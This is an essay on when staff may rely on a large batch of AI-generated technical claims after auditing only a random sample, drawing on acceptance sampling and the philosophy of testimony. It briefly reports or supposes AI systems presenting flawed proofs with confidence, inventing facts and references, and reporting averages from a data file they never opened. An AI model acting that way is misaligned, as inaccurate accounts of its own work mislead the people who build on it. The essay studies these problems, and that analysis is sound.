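# Accepting AI-Generated Technical Claims When Only a Sample Has Been Checked

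## The decision to rely on claims nobody has checked

Default acceptance is the policy of relying on a claim without checking it until a reason against it appears. Most people follow it for most of what they hear. A traveller who is told a platform number, for example, walks to that platform without checking it. Whether to follow the policy has become a pressing question in technical work because AI systems now write more proofs, data analyses, code and reports than any staff can read through. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, write that libraries and repositories face this problem because generating claims scales far more easily than verifying them, so a reviewer may have to decide on a whole document after checking a small fraction of it. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, expect that if AI-produced research results keep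 arriving at the present rate, most will be checked by software or not at all.

Suppose an AI system gives a company's research staff 1,000 technical claims, including theorems, numbers computed from the company's data, and descriptions of what pieces of code do. The staff want to build on these claims but have time to audit only 60. If each audit takes one person half a working day, auditing 60 claims takes 30 working days, while auditing all 1,000 would take 500, or more than two years. The staff must therefore decide whether to rely on the other 940 claims without checking them.

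### Claims, batches, audits and defeaters

A claim is a single statement that a person can judge true or false on its own, such as "The function returns the list in ascending order." "The function is well designed" does not qualify unless someone specifies what would make it false. The figure of 1,000 counts claims rather than pages, and one paragraph of an AI-written report can easily hold half a dozen.

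A batch is a set of claims from one source that the staff accept or reject under one rule. They could treat all 1,000 claims as one batch, or put the theorems in one batch and the numbers in another. This choice affects the error rate, which is the share of false claims in a batch. If ten of the 1,000 claims are false, a single batch has an error rate of 1%. If all ten are among 100 theorems, a separate batch of theorems has an error rate of 10% and the remaining claims have an error rate of zero. Nobody can know a batch's error rate for certain without auditing all of it, and the staff can only count the false claims among the 60 they audited.

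An audit is an examination thorough enough to find a claim false if it is false. Much of what people call checking is less thorough. Eigner and colleagues distinguish the author's claim from the artefact someone runs to check it (a script, a simulation, a formal proof) and from the tool's verdict, which concerns only the artefact. If the script uses different data from the data the claim is about, the tool can correctly report success while the claim is false. An audit therefore also requires comparing the script with the claim. Bańka and Chudziak build this strict standard into their model by assuming that a checker never misjudges a claim he examines, and they list this assumption among their study's limits. Real checkers do misjudge claims, but the example assumes that the 60 audits meet the strict standard.

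A defeater is a reason that removes the right to rely on a claim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*, following the philosopher John Pollock, distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. If an engineer runs the sorting function and gets a list out of order, she has a rebutting defeater for the claim that it sorts in ascending order. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that one's grounds for a claim do not indicate that it is true. In Pollock's example, a factory visitor sees red widgets on the assembly line, then learns that red lamps are shining on them. The widgets may well be red, but the visitor has lost his reason for thinking so. Similarly, the staff would have an undercutting defeater if they found from a log that the AI system had never opened the data file from which it reported 200 averages, though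 any of the averages could still be right.

The two kinds differ in how many claims they remove from use. The badly sorted list removes one, while the unopened file removes 200, even though nobody has shown any of those 200 to be wrong.

### Using a claim and believing it

To accept a claim is to use it as a premise in one's work, which philosophers distinguish from believing it. *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, by Soter, quotes the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who in 1989 defined accepting something as adopting a "policy of deeming, positing, or postulating" it as a premise. A person can decide to accept something, whereas belief forms more or less by itself in response to evidence. A person can also accept a claim in one setting but not in another. Soter gives the example of a lawyer who accepts her client's innocence while she tries the case, although the evidence has persuaded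 her that he is guilty.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accepting a claim involves deciding to stop inquiring and to act as though the matter were settled, which leaves a person free to reopen it when new evidence or risks appear. The encyclopedia gives examples of acceptance without belief and of belief without acceptance. Bas van Fraassen argued that scientists often work from a theory that they do not believe is literally true. In Michael Bratman's example, a person about to climb a ladder believes that it is stable but does not accept this until he has tested it, because so much depends on it.

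Belief should depend on the evidence, while acceptance should also depend on the consequences of being wrong and the effort of checking. Suppose an engineer is 97% confident in claim 417, which gives a program's peak memory use. She can reasonably rely on it to plan next week's test run, where a mistake would waste an afternoon, and refuse to rely on it when the company orders hardware, even though her confidence is the same. Bratman (1992) argues more generally, in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a proposition in one context and not in another.

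The difference between believing claims and accepting them grows with the size of the batch. If the engineer is 99% confident of each of the 1,000 claims, and errors are independent, the probability that all 1,000 are true is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. She should expect about ten errors, and would be foolish to believe that there are none. She may still accept every claim if the benefit to her of the 990 or so true ones outweighs the harm from the false ones.

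Acceptance can hide accumulated doubt, however. Cohen argued in a 1992 book that belief comes in degrees while acceptance is all or nothing, and that a person who accepts a set of premises also accepts whatever she thinks follows from them. An engineer who bases a design on 20 of the claims, each with a 1% chance of being false, therefore treats the design as sound. Unless she accounts for the doubt about each claim, she will overlook that the probability of all 20 being true is only about 82%.

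Keeping acceptance separate from belief also takes effort. On Soter's account, beliefs guide reasoning by default and without supervision, so a person who accepts a claim she does not believe has to keep her actual belief from having its usual effects. People will probably take a number that has sat unmarked in a spreadsheet for six months as established fact, even if its first user did not believe it. Staff who accept unaudited claims do well to note next to each one that nobody has audited it.

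### Three policies for the 940

Under default acceptance, or "accept until refuted", all 940 unaudited claims go into use on the first day, and each stays in use until someone finds a reason to reject it. The staff can use their 60 audits to check whichever claims arouse suspicion. With an error rate of 1%, nine or ten of the 940 claims will typically be false, but the company benefits from the other 930 immediately.

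Under "reject until verified", the company uses none of the 940 unchecked claims. Rejecting a claim here means not using it, and the staff need not think it false. As long as the audits are good, no false claim enters the work. However, about 930 true claims also go unused, and the company, which ordered 1,000 claims, can use at most 60.

Under "accept if a sample passes", the staff decide in advance how many false claims they will tolerate (none, say), audit 60 claims drawn at random, and use the result to accept or reject the other 940 together. Manufacturers call this method acceptance sampling and call the batch a "lot". *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, an entry in the handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, describes it as "the middle of the road" between no inspection and complete inspection. The US military first applied it to bullets during the Second World War, because testing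 every bullet would have left none to ship, but shipping them untested would have risked failures in battle.

NIST calls for sampling when the test destroys the item, when complete inspection costs too much, or when it takes too long. Auditing a claim doesn't destroy it, so only cost and time apply to the 1,000 claims, and the staff can keep auditing after the first 60 if the result leaves them uneasy. NIST also says the main purpose of the method is to decide whether a lot is likely to be acceptable, not to estimate its quality. Even if all 60 audited claims are true, the rule doesn't support a statement by staff that the batch is 99% correct.

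With sampling, whether a claim is accepted depends on the other claims in its batch. The staff would reject a true theorem if some of the audited numbers were wrong, and accept a false one if all 60 audited claims were correct. Partly for this reason, they may want different policies for different claims. They could verify each of the few claims that someone's safety depends on, and sample the rest as a separate batch.

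If claim 417 is not among the 60, it is unaudited under all of these policies, but the staff's grounds for accepting it differ. If nobody has sampled the batch, the staff have only their general knowledge of the AI system and the fact that no reason for doubt has come up. If they have sampled it, they also have evidence about the batch as a whole. That evidence bears on claim 417 because the random draw gave it the same chance of selection as any other claim. Had the staff audited the first 60 claims in the file, or the 60 that looked easiest, claim 417 might have had no chance of selection, and they would have roughly the same grounds for accepting it as before the audit.

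Checking a sample can also weaken the case for relying on an unchecked claim. If six of the 60 audited claims turn out false, the staff have a rebutting defeater for each of the six (evidence that it is false). They also have an undercutting defeater for the 940 unchecked claims (a reason to doubt their source), since the source has proved unreliable on this batch. The staff can then no longer rely on claim 417, although nobody has read it. They would have used it if they had not sampled the batch.

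### Why technical claims are harder

Relying on unchecked claims works tolerably well in daily life, partly because people discover mistakes without looking for them. Someone who hears that the pharmacy closes at eight and goes there at seven will find out if the information was wrong, and will have lost only one trip. Mistakes in technical claims are often much harder to correct.

AI-generated technical claims can be hard to check, even for specialists. In early 2026 a team of 11 people set up First Proof, a test in which AI systems had a week to prove ten lemmas (intermediate results) from papers that team members had written but not yet released. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reported that five of the ten proofs from OpenAI's model appeared to be correct, as did six of Google DeepMind's, though experts were divided over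 one of the six. These two small batches therefore had error rates of around half, and it took specialists to find that out. Mohammed Abouzaid, a mathematician on the team, said the round had taught them how difficult checking the results can be. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) likewise says of such problems that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review".

Part of the difficulty was that wrong proofs looked like correct ones. Scientific American reported that the models would cite a published result as if it were stronger than it is, or make a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation. A non-expert sees the same notation and the same confident conclusion whether or not the proof is correct. The developer's confidence was not a safe guide either. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that experts judged one submission incorrect even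 though OpenAI had been confident in it. Newer models may well make fewer such mistakes, but a lower error rate does not make the remaining ones easier to spot.

Technical claims also build on one another. If 40 later claims depend on a lemma, an error in the lemma leaves all 40 unsupported. They may still be true, but the staff have no reason to use them unless someone finds another proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats learning that a ground for one's belief is false as a separate form of defeat. Among the 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, one sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related papers, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The error rate does not account for this dependence. One false claim in 1,000 is an error rate of 0.1%,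 even if a large part of the batch depends on that claim.

Accepting claims by default is riskier when few people can recognise a false claim and doing so takes them days. Under that policy, a false claim is corrected only if somebody happens to find evidence against it, so it can stay in use for a long time while other work comes to depend on it. But the difficulty of checking is also a reason against rejecting claims until they are verified, because the more work each check takes, the fewer claims ever come into use. To choose between the two policies, the staff need to know how often the source errs and what an error would do, as well as how hard the claims are to check.

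### The order of the decisions

Before the staff open the file, they have to decide whether a source's assertion is in itself any reason to rely on a claim. Theories of testimony disagree about this. The staff also have to decide whether an AI system's output earns the presumption they would give a colleague's word, who has to supply evidence while there is none, and how sure they must be before using a claim. Only then is it worth working out how to draw the sample of 60, and what error rate they could rule out if all 60 claims proved true. A low error rate for the whole batch does not settle whether a particular report in it is free of errors, or whether claim 417 is true, so the staff have to assess those separately. They also have to assess the quality of the audits, since a clean result means less if the checkers overlook mistakes. If the claims have been in use for some months and nobody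 has refuted one, whether that counts in their favour depends on who was looking for errors and how hard.

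## Whether being told something is a reason to believe it

Most of what a person knows about history, medicine, distant places or her own birth comes from other people. Philosophers call all such telling testimony, not just what is said in court. Almost everyone agrees that people learn from testimony, but philosophers dispute what gives a hearer the right to believe it. Even David Hume, whom the more demanding side claims as its ancestor, thought no reasoning "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from testimony (quoted in Gelfert 2018, *Testimony*).

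Graham's *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (2016) describes a man who asks a stranger where she grew up. She says Spokane, a city he has never heard of, and he has no evidence about whether she is trustworthy. Followers of the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid hold that he may reasonably believe her, while followers of Hume hold that he should suspend belief until he has some reason to think her sincere and well informed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* calls Hume's followers reductionists, because they reduce the justification for believing testimony to perception, memory and inference. Reid's followers are non-reductionists, who treat testimony as a basic source of justification.

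### Hume, Reid and the circle

According to Hume, a report is evidence much as a dark cloud is evidence of rain, because experience has shown that the two usually go together. A woman who has checked twenty of her neighbour's reports and found them true has reason to believe the next one. In "Of Miracles", a chapter of his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume argued that when a report conflicts with the rest of experience, the hearer has to weigh the reliability of the witness against the evidence that such things don't happen. *Against Gullibility* (Fricker 1994) calls this clash a "Humean collision" and adds that the hearer should use his estimate of the speaker's trustworthiness from before she made the strange claim. If he first lowers that estimate because the claim is strange and then weighs the strangeness against her word, he has in effect counted it twice.

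Reid thought that God, or nature, had given people two matching dispositions. They tend to tell the truth, which he called the principle of veracity, and they tend to believe what they hear, which he called the principle of credulity. They also have some sense of when to distrust a speaker. He compared testimony to perception. People don't test their eyes before believing that there is a table in front of them, and whatever entitles them to rely on sight should also entitle them to rely on testimony. The comparison is imperfect because a speaker, unlike a table, can have a motive to deceive.

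C. A. J. Coady (1992) gave the best-known negative argument for Reid's side. Suppose a hearer wants to establish that people generally tell the truth. He can check what Alice told him by asking Bill, and check Bill by asking Carly. He must then check Carly by going back to Alice or Bill, which is circular, or by asking a fourth person, who raises the same doubt. He could check the facts himself, but nobody has the time or means to confirm a fair sample of what they have heard about history, medicine and biology. If people had to complete this check before they had the right to believe testimony, they would know hardly anything from one another. They plainly do know a great deal this way, so their right to believe testimony cannot depend on the check.

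Fricker concedes much of this. She thinks a general check on the reliability of testimony is hopeless, because every child acquires her language and her picture of the world by trusting the adults around her. But she argues that a hearer needs only grounds for trusting a particular speaker about a particular statement, and he can often get them without relying on anyone else's word. If a colleague says there is milk in the fridge, he can open the door and look. A general check also wouldn't settle whether to believe a particular statement. Even if testimony is reliable on the whole, a usually careful witness may be wrong about something she is emotionally involved in, and a notoriously inaccurate man is still probably right about what he had for breakfast.

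This seems a good answer to the argument from circularity, which works only against the view that a hearer must show that testimony as a whole is reliable. The answer leaves open how often a hearer has grounds for trusting a particular speaker, and Fricker herself says that hearers will not always have them.

### Burge's argument from reason

The philosopher Tyler Burge tried to show that the right to believe testimony follows from the nature of reason. In "Content Preservation" (1993) he defended the Acceptance Principle: if someone presents a proposition as true and the hearer understands it, the hearer is entitled to accept it unless he has stronger reasons not to. Graham makes clear that "accept" here means believe, not merely use as a premise.

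"Entitled" is a technical term too. In *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, Malmgren (2006) explains that Burge recognises two kinds of warrant, or support for a belief. Justification consists of reasons that a person has and can call to mind, while entitlement is support that she need not have access to or even be able to understand. A small child who believes that the dog is on the sofa because she sees it there is entitled to her belief, even though she cannot explain why eyesight is reliable. Burge holds that hearers are in a similar position, so the man who believes the woman from Spokane needs no evidence that she is reliable.

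Burge's argument, as Graham reconstructs it, runs roughly as follows:

1. An assertion that a hearer can understand is a sign that a rational being produced it.
2. A rational being has mostly true beliefs in normal conditions, because to have perception, memory and reason is to form true beliefs reliably by means of them.
3. A rational being asserts what it believes, and only on matters where it is competent.
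4. So an intelligible assertion is a sign of truth, and a hearer may believe it unless he has evidence against it.

Burge thinks reflection alone can establish an entitlement to believe what we are told, without any survey of how often people tell the truth. *Interlocution, Perception, and Memory* (Burge, 1997) bases this entitlement on a presumed conceptual relation between assertion, reason and truth, so it would hold among any rational beings.

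Graham grants the inference from intelligible speech to a rational speaker, which is hard to deny. But a hearer must still know what the speaker said, and he learns that by hearing or reading the words. Burge holds that perceiving the words only makes understanding possible and contributes nothing to the hearer's warrant for believing what was said, while Malmgren argues that it does contribute. If she is right, the warrant always depends partly on the hearer's senses, although he might still have the right to believe what he hears.

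Burge later undermined the step from rationality to true belief. In the 1990s he held that any being that perceives must perceive reliably in normal conditions, but by 2003 he had given this up. As Graham points out, people learn much of what they report at least partly by perception. If reflection alone cannot show that perception is reliable, it is hard to see how it could show that reports are reliable.

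The step to sincerity looks weakest, because lying can be rational. A man selling a car with a failing gearbox has a self-interested reason to say that the gearbox is fine. Burge replied that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of anybody's interests. The seller's lie serves his interests but fails at this function, so he is only partly rational. Hearers may presume that a speaker is fully rational until they see a sign of some special interest.

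But a thing can have a function and seldom fulfil it. Graham's example is a rabbit's mechanism for detecting danger, which may raise more false alarms than true ones and still keep enough rabbits alive. So even if presenting the truth is a function of reason, rational beings may not do it most of the time. He also thinks reason could have the function of supporting truth impersonally without having the function of presenting it to other people. A mind could be excellent at finding things out and have no tendency to share them honestly.

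None of this refutes the Acceptance Principle. Graham grants it for the sake of argument and doubts only Burge's account of its basis. He mentions an alternative, that testimony is reliable because of contingent facts about human social life. The difference matters when the speaker isn't part of that life. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey describes someone who sees aliens from another planet drop a notebook, written in what appears to be English, reporting that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. The text is intelligible, its source is presumably rational, and the reader has no evidence against it, so Burge's argument seems to give her a right to believe it. Critics of the default think believing it would be irrational, and they have a point, because she has no idea whether these aliens write diaries or jokes. Anyone who agrees but would still believe the woman from Spokane is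 probably relying on knowledge about people.

### Fricker's case for monitoring the speaker

Fricker counts a speaker as trustworthy about a particular statement if the speaker is sincere in making it and competent on the matter, meaning that if she sincerely asserted it, it would be true. People lie and make honest mistakes, and on some subjects false statements are quite common. If a significant share of the things of some kind lack a property, it is unreasonable to conclude that one of them has it merely because it belongs to that kind. A significant share of assertions are false, so the fact that somebody asserted something is not enough reason to believe it. The hearer must always make some assessment of the speaker.

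The assessment she requires is light, and she does not expect anyone to vet a passer-by before asking him the time. The hearer has to monitor the speaker throughout the exchange, mostly unconsciously, so that he would notice and respond to any signs of untrustworthiness. He may assume the speaker is sincere if he is alert for signs of deceit and sees none. He may assume the speaker is competent only on subjects where nearly everyone is nearly always right, such as their own name, where they work, or the familiar objects in front of them. On all other subjects, he needs specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities and circumstances.

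On Fricker's account, a hearer needs to know something about a speaker's competence before believing her technical claims. If a stranger on a train says that she works in Leeds, her fellow passenger is entitled to believe her. But if she says that every bounded operator of a certain sort has an invariant subspace, he would need to know something about her as a mathematician, however honest she looks.

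Some critics think the demand for monitoring excludes too much. Three-year-olds have no independent evidence that their parents are reliable, yet they surely learn from them, and a visitor to a foreign city seems justified in believing a stranger's directions to his hotel. Fricker later exempted young children from this demand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a reply to the second example, that the visitor can draw on what he knows of the context even if he knows very little about the stranger.

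Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, draws on psychological research to argue that hearers who monitor speakers do no better than hearers who trust blindly. Other researchers read the evidence more favourably. But even Fricker claims only that hearers can often detect a lie from a speaker's manner, and she admits that an honest mistake is harder to detect. Most errors in technical work are probably honest, so watching the speaker won't help much compared with knowing whether she is good at the subject.

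### Lackey's division of labour

Lackey's position lies between the two camps. She holds that the speaker must in fact be a reliable reporter, and that the hearer must have some reasons, not drawn from testimony, that make it not irrational to rely on the speaker. Reductionists require more of the hearer. The alien notebook shows why the hearer needs such reasons, since its reader has none.

The requirement on the speaker deals with people who are unreliable but sound normal. Imagine a pharmacist who seems competent but has for years confused two drugs with similar names. A customer who asks her about the dose has ordinary reasons for relying on a pharmacist and sees no sign of trouble. If his justification depended only on his own reasons, he would be as justified as the customer of a good pharmacist. On Lackey's view, he has done nothing unreasonable but still lacks justification, because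 the pharmacist is unreliable. On Burge's view, he would probably still be entitled to believe her. Graham explains that Burge lets a hearer keep his entitlement even when his informant is regularly insincere or incompetent, provided he has no reason to suspect it.

Burge's verdict is useful for judging whether the customer behaved reasonably. Lackey's also depends on whether he had a good source, but it is harder to apply in practice because a hearer cannot tell from their own perspective whether the speaker has met her half of the requirement.

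### How much of expert knowledge is trust

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in articles of 1985 and 1991 that experts rely on testimony more than other people do. Álvarez and Espinosa (2024), in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios producidos por IA*, quote his conclusion that in modern science trust is often "more basic than empirical data". They connect it with specialisation, the mixing of disciplines and the growing role of technology.

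In a large physics experiment, for example, one member of the team understands the detector, another the statistics, and a third the theory that predicts what they should see. They all sign the paper, though none of them could assess all of its evidence alone. A physicist who believed only what she had checked herself would have to train in several other specialties before she could believe her own team's result.

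Mathematicians rely on testimony too, although in principle anyone can follow a proof. A number theorist who needs a result from geometry may read the statement of the theorem and leave its eighty-page proof to the geometers. Her own theorem then depends on work she has not examined. Hardwig even said that beliefs based on testimony are often better than beliefs based on direct evidence. The number theorist, for example, has weaker training in geometry, so if she worked through the proof herself, she might well miss a gap that a geometer would have caught.

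This practice is hard for a strict reductionist to justify. The number theorist can say she trusts the geometer because he has a good record and other geometers use his theorem, but she learned most of that from other mathematicians. Strict reductionism doesn't allow reasons that themselves rest on testimony, so she has few left. Fricker's less strict version lets a hearer use everything she already knows, including what others have told her.

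However, the number theorist knows a good deal about the people whose unchecked work she relies on. She would probably not build on an eighty-page proof that arrived unsigned, so expert practice does not support trusting just anyone.

### What a default right permits

If Reid's side is correct, hearers have a default right to believe what people tell them. The right is defeasible, but versions of the view differ over what defeats it. Fricker distinguishes strong evidence that the speaker is untrustworthy from circumstances that only raise the question of whether she is. If a hearer learns that a surveyor invented her measurements last year, he should stop believing her. If he learns only that she took today's measurements in thick fog, on the more cautious versions he may no longer presume that she is right and has to look into it.

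Versions also differ over whether the hearer must watch for such circumstances. In the version Fricker formulates and attacks, he need not, and "someone told me so" is a complete defence of his belief. Some non-reductionists do require him to watch for them. Fricker argues that this is almost the same as requiring him to assess the speaker. If she is right, the two camps differ less in practice than their slogans suggest.

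A hearer can have a default right to believe a statement without knowing how likely it is to be true. Fricker warns against confusing this right, which is a rule about what hearers may believe, with the factual claim that speakers mainly tell the truth. Burge does think that entitlement requires testimony to be reliable in normal conditions, but Graham uses "reliable" to mean successful more often than not. By that definition, testimony would qualify whether it was true 55% or 99% of the time. A hearer who knows only that he is entitled to believe such statements therefore has no basis for predicting how many of a hundred are false.

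The right to believe what we are told does not make a statement better supported as people repeat it. Malmgren explains that, for Burge, testimony passes the speaker's warrant on to the hearer when all goes well, but does not add to it. If ten people repeat what one geologist told them and none has looked at the rock, an eleventh who hears it from them has only the geologist's grounds. If the geologist was guessing, there was no warrant to pass on, so the eleventh person does not know the statement is true, though he may be reasonable in believing it.

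Finally, having a right to believe a statement does not settle whether to act on it when a lot depends on its being true, as Bratman's ladder example showed.

### What supports the default among people

Fricker argues that even a limited presumption that speakers are sincere, and competent about everyday matters, holds only because of what people are like in the communities we know. There, people who seem sincere nearly always are, and people are nearly always right about everyday matters. She says that in a community where this was not so, knowledge from testimony would be harder to get, though the language might survive. If she is correct, the right to believe people depends on whatever keeps them honest and careful.

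A shared interest in the truth can support trust in what a speaker says. Two people carrying a piano downstairs both suffer if one miscounts the steps. A passer-by gains nothing by sending a visitor the wrong way. Paul Faulkner, whose theory of trust Álvarez and Espinosa set out, adds that a speaker may be honest because she sees that someone depends on her. This support fails when the speaker profits from the hearer's mistake, as the man with the failing gearbox does.

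Reputation can keep even a selfish speaker honest. Álvarez and Espinosa observe that a person known to be untruthful loses her credibility and other social goods that come from being trusted. This works only if somebody finds out and the speaker expects to deal again with people who will hear about it, so it restrains a village doctor more than a stranger at a bus stop.

Institutions add formal sanctions to the informal damage of a bad reputation. The sociologist Robert Merton described science as having norms that its members regard as binding, tied to a system that rewards contributions to knowledge. A scientist who fabricates data can lose her job. Sanctions affect competence as well as honesty, because someone who will be penalized for an error has a reason to check first, or to keep quiet when she is unsure. Expert testimony may be reliable partly because experts leave out claims they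 are unsure of.

A hearer can also ask questions. When the man in Graham's conversation supposes that it must rain all the time in Spokane, the stranger corrects him and says the weather there is nothing like Seattle's. A hearer can ask a speaker how she knows, and "I measured it twice" gives him better grounds than "I read it somewhere". Questions can bring out honest mistakes too, which her manner would not reveal. For example, a mathematician who has misremembered a theorem may notice the error when a colleague asks her to state its conditions.

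## Whether AI output earns the presumption given to a person's word

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Tyler Burge*, Burge's 1998 paper "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" extended his account of testimony to other minds and to computer-aided proof. If his argument also covers today's AI systems, people are entitled to believe AI output by default, before anyone has found out how often it is right.

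### Burge on computer proof

The usual example is the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. In the 1970s Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the theorem to 1,834 cases and had a computer check them, because the calculation was far too long for a person. Every known proof still requires a computer to check.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko concluded in 1979 that mathematics had become partly experimental. He thought that anyone who believes the four-color theorem because of the computer printout relies on the premise that carefully written programs reliably produce true results. Only experience can support that premise. Burge disagreed and compared the computer with memory. A mathematician in the middle of a long proof may use a lemma she remembers proving yesterday without first testing her memory. Her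 ground for believing the lemma is the proof she remembers, not a statistic about how often she remembers correctly. Burge's rule was that "resources for rationality are, other things equal, to be believed", and he counted Appel and Haken's computer as such a resource.

The argument requires that the machine carry out reasoning on people's behalf and that its output be an intelligible statement of what that reasoning established. If both are true, people are entitled to believe the output unless they learn of a bug or a faulty chip.

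A language model easily produces intelligible output, but it is much less clear that it carries out people's reasoning for them. Appel and Haken could have said at any moment which case their program was checking and how. A language model's developers know how they trained it, but they generally cannot tell from the trained network what steps lead to the output "Lemma 12 holds". The staff with the 1,000 claims therefore cannot treat that output as their own reasoning done faster.

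A mathematician doesn't know in detail how her own memory works either, but when she remembers a lemma, she recovers reasoning she once went through and understood. No person has gone through the reasoning behind a language model's new lemma. Relying on the model is more like relying on a colleague, whose brain is just as hard to read, and Burge had a different argument for believing colleagues. According to *A Priori Testimony Revisited* (2013), he gives a hearer default entitlements to rely on her understanding of the words and on the rationality of their source. The second entitlement depends on intelligible speech coming from a rational speaker, which was hard to doubt when people wrote all fluent text. A language model can produce a fluent proof of a false theorem as easily as of a true one, so a reader who knows that a model wrote the text can no longer treat its fluency as a sign of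 rationality.

Burge's argument does seem to work for a proof checker. If an AI system outputs a proof in the Lean language, a program that people wrote and understand tests each step much as a logician would. The staff can rely on the checker as Appel and Haken relied on their program, even if the proof is too long to read and nobody knows how the system found it. They then have a right to believe the theorem as written in Lean. That right doesn't extend to an English description of the theorem, and most of the 1,000 claims, such as averages and descriptions of code, have no Lean proof.

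### The case against

In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) start from the common view that nobody can hold a machine morally responsible for what it does. They combine this with the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that asserting something is an act the speaker must answer for. She commits herself to giving reasons if challenged and to acting in line with what she said. Brandom's example is a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but makes no move to leave. The child doesn't grasp what the words commit him to, so he cannot really mean them. If only a being that can answer for its words can assert anything, machines assert nothing, and Sparrow and Flenady conclude that machine "assertions" in themselves give nobody a reason to believe them.

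That sounds too strong, since people learn from machines all the time, but another of Brandom's examples shows how the position allows for this. Someone has trained a parrot to squawk "That is red" reliably when it sees something red. A listener in the next room can infer that something red is there, just as she could from a photocell. But she is relying on her knowledge that the parrot squawks this when it sees red things, not on the parrot's word. Machine output can likewise be evidence for someone who has found that it matches the facts. She can then vouch for the machine, and other people can rely on her. Sparrow and Flenady think that almost everyone who appears to rely on a machine is really relying on a designer, manufacturer or regulator who has vouched for it. When nobody has vouched for it, they call the result a testimony gap.

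A person who vouches for a machine must be able to give reasons for thinking it reliable, though she need not know how it works. If someone disputes an output, "the machine said so" may excuse her, but it does not justify the claim. Sparrow and Flenady allow that someone of proven judgement may need only to have observed the machine's reliability over time. They also warn against holding people responsible for outputs they could not assess. If a manager orders a junior engineer to sign for 940 claims that she has no time to read, her signature adds nothing to the evidence for them.

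TsviBT, who writes on the forum LessWrong, raised a related objection in *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), arguing that people read each other's words largely to learn about the thinking that produced them. They want to ask the writer what else she considered, watch her correct herself, and trust her less next time if she was wrong. They also want to know where a claim comes from, because several people may be repeating a single witness. TsviBT thinks text from a language model mixes together claims without their sources and has no thinker behind it to question.

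This argument is partly out of date, because AI systems can now run experiments and revise their conclusions over many steps, which TsviBT said the system that produced the text would not do. But he also said that even if language models turned out to have minds, their text would not be the testimony of the person who posts it. An engineer who pastes 30 of the claims into a report under her own name leads her readers to think that she has grounds for them.

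Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, asks how a reader could decide whether to believe a chatbot without already knowing the answer. He considers five methods that people use for claims they find online:

- **Authority.** A reader may believe an encyclopedia because its editors care about getting things right. Magnus thinks a chatbot cannot have authority of this kind, because it produces words without any concern for whether they are true.
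- **Style.** Someone who writes like a physicist usually knows some physics, because people tend to pick up the language and the subject together. A language model can produce the language without the knowledge.
- **Plausibility.** A reader can reject an absurd claim. In 2023 ChatGPT 3.5 stated that the "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis" was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, which is obviously wrong from the name alone. But a plausible claim may be a guess, and a chatbot does not reliably mark its guesses.
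- **Calibration.** A reader can ask about things she knows, and trust the source on the rest if it does well. ChatGPT could give a good answer about inductive risk, a well-known topic in philosophy of science, and then a bad one about this closely related thesis.
- **Comparing sources.** Asking the same chatbot again, or a similar one, adds little. A reader who also consults reference works may not need the chatbot.

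These examples come from an early system, and Magnus says his survey does not prove that chatbots can never be trusted. Newer systems can look up sources and run calculations, which should prevent some of these errors. His objection to judging by style still applies, however, as the convincing but wrong First Proof submissions showed.

In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) grants that generative AI is usually right but denies that a person can gain knowledge just by trusting it, because he thinks knowledge requires a source that could not easily have been wrong. His evidence is that these systems sometimes invent facts and references, then withdraw them as soon as the user objects. He contrasts them with experts, who try to be accurate even when they make mistakes, and with liars, who would probably defend their lies. Pritchard concludes that generative AI is fundamentally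 indifferent to truth, so its false answers can appear where users don't expect them.

This argument treats all generative AI alike, but how easily a system could have been wrong depends on what it was doing. An average it produced from memory could surely have been wrong more easily than one it computed by running a script. Pritchard also accepts that people can gain knowledge with the help of generative AI if they check its output. He objects only to relying on its word without checking, which is what the staff would be doing with the unaudited claims.

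### The case for

Some philosophers think a speaker's state of mind matters less than these critics suppose. Pritchard discusses Lackey's example of a creationist who teaches evolution well because it is her job, though she believes none of it. Pritchard says her pupils would feel betrayed if they found out, but also that they can and should rely on what she tells them. Lackey goes further and holds that they gain knowledge from her because her statements are reliable. If a speaker can pass on knowledge without believing what she says, a machine's lack of beliefs doesn't rule it out as a source of knowledge.

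Critics can reply that the teacher repeats what biologists discovered and do believe. The example therefore fits an AI system that summarises a textbook better than one that outputs a new theorem, since perhaps nobody knows that the theorem is true. A defender could answer that a process can produce truths even if nobody in it is sincere. A commenter on TsviBT's essay described a fantasy role-playing game in which the players correctly solved a real logic puzzle while pretending to be magicians. This answer seems right, but it means that the staff are entitled to believe the output only if the process behind it is reliable, and they cannot tell that from the claim itself.

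The example of an anonymous note also makes accountability seem less essential. If someone leaves a note under a windscreen wiper to say that the back tyre is flat, the driver can't hold the writer to account, but she would be foolish to ignore it. Sparrow and Flenady could answer that a person still made the assertion and could have been asked about it. The driver also knows roughly why people leave such notes, but she doesn't know why an AI produces most of its output.

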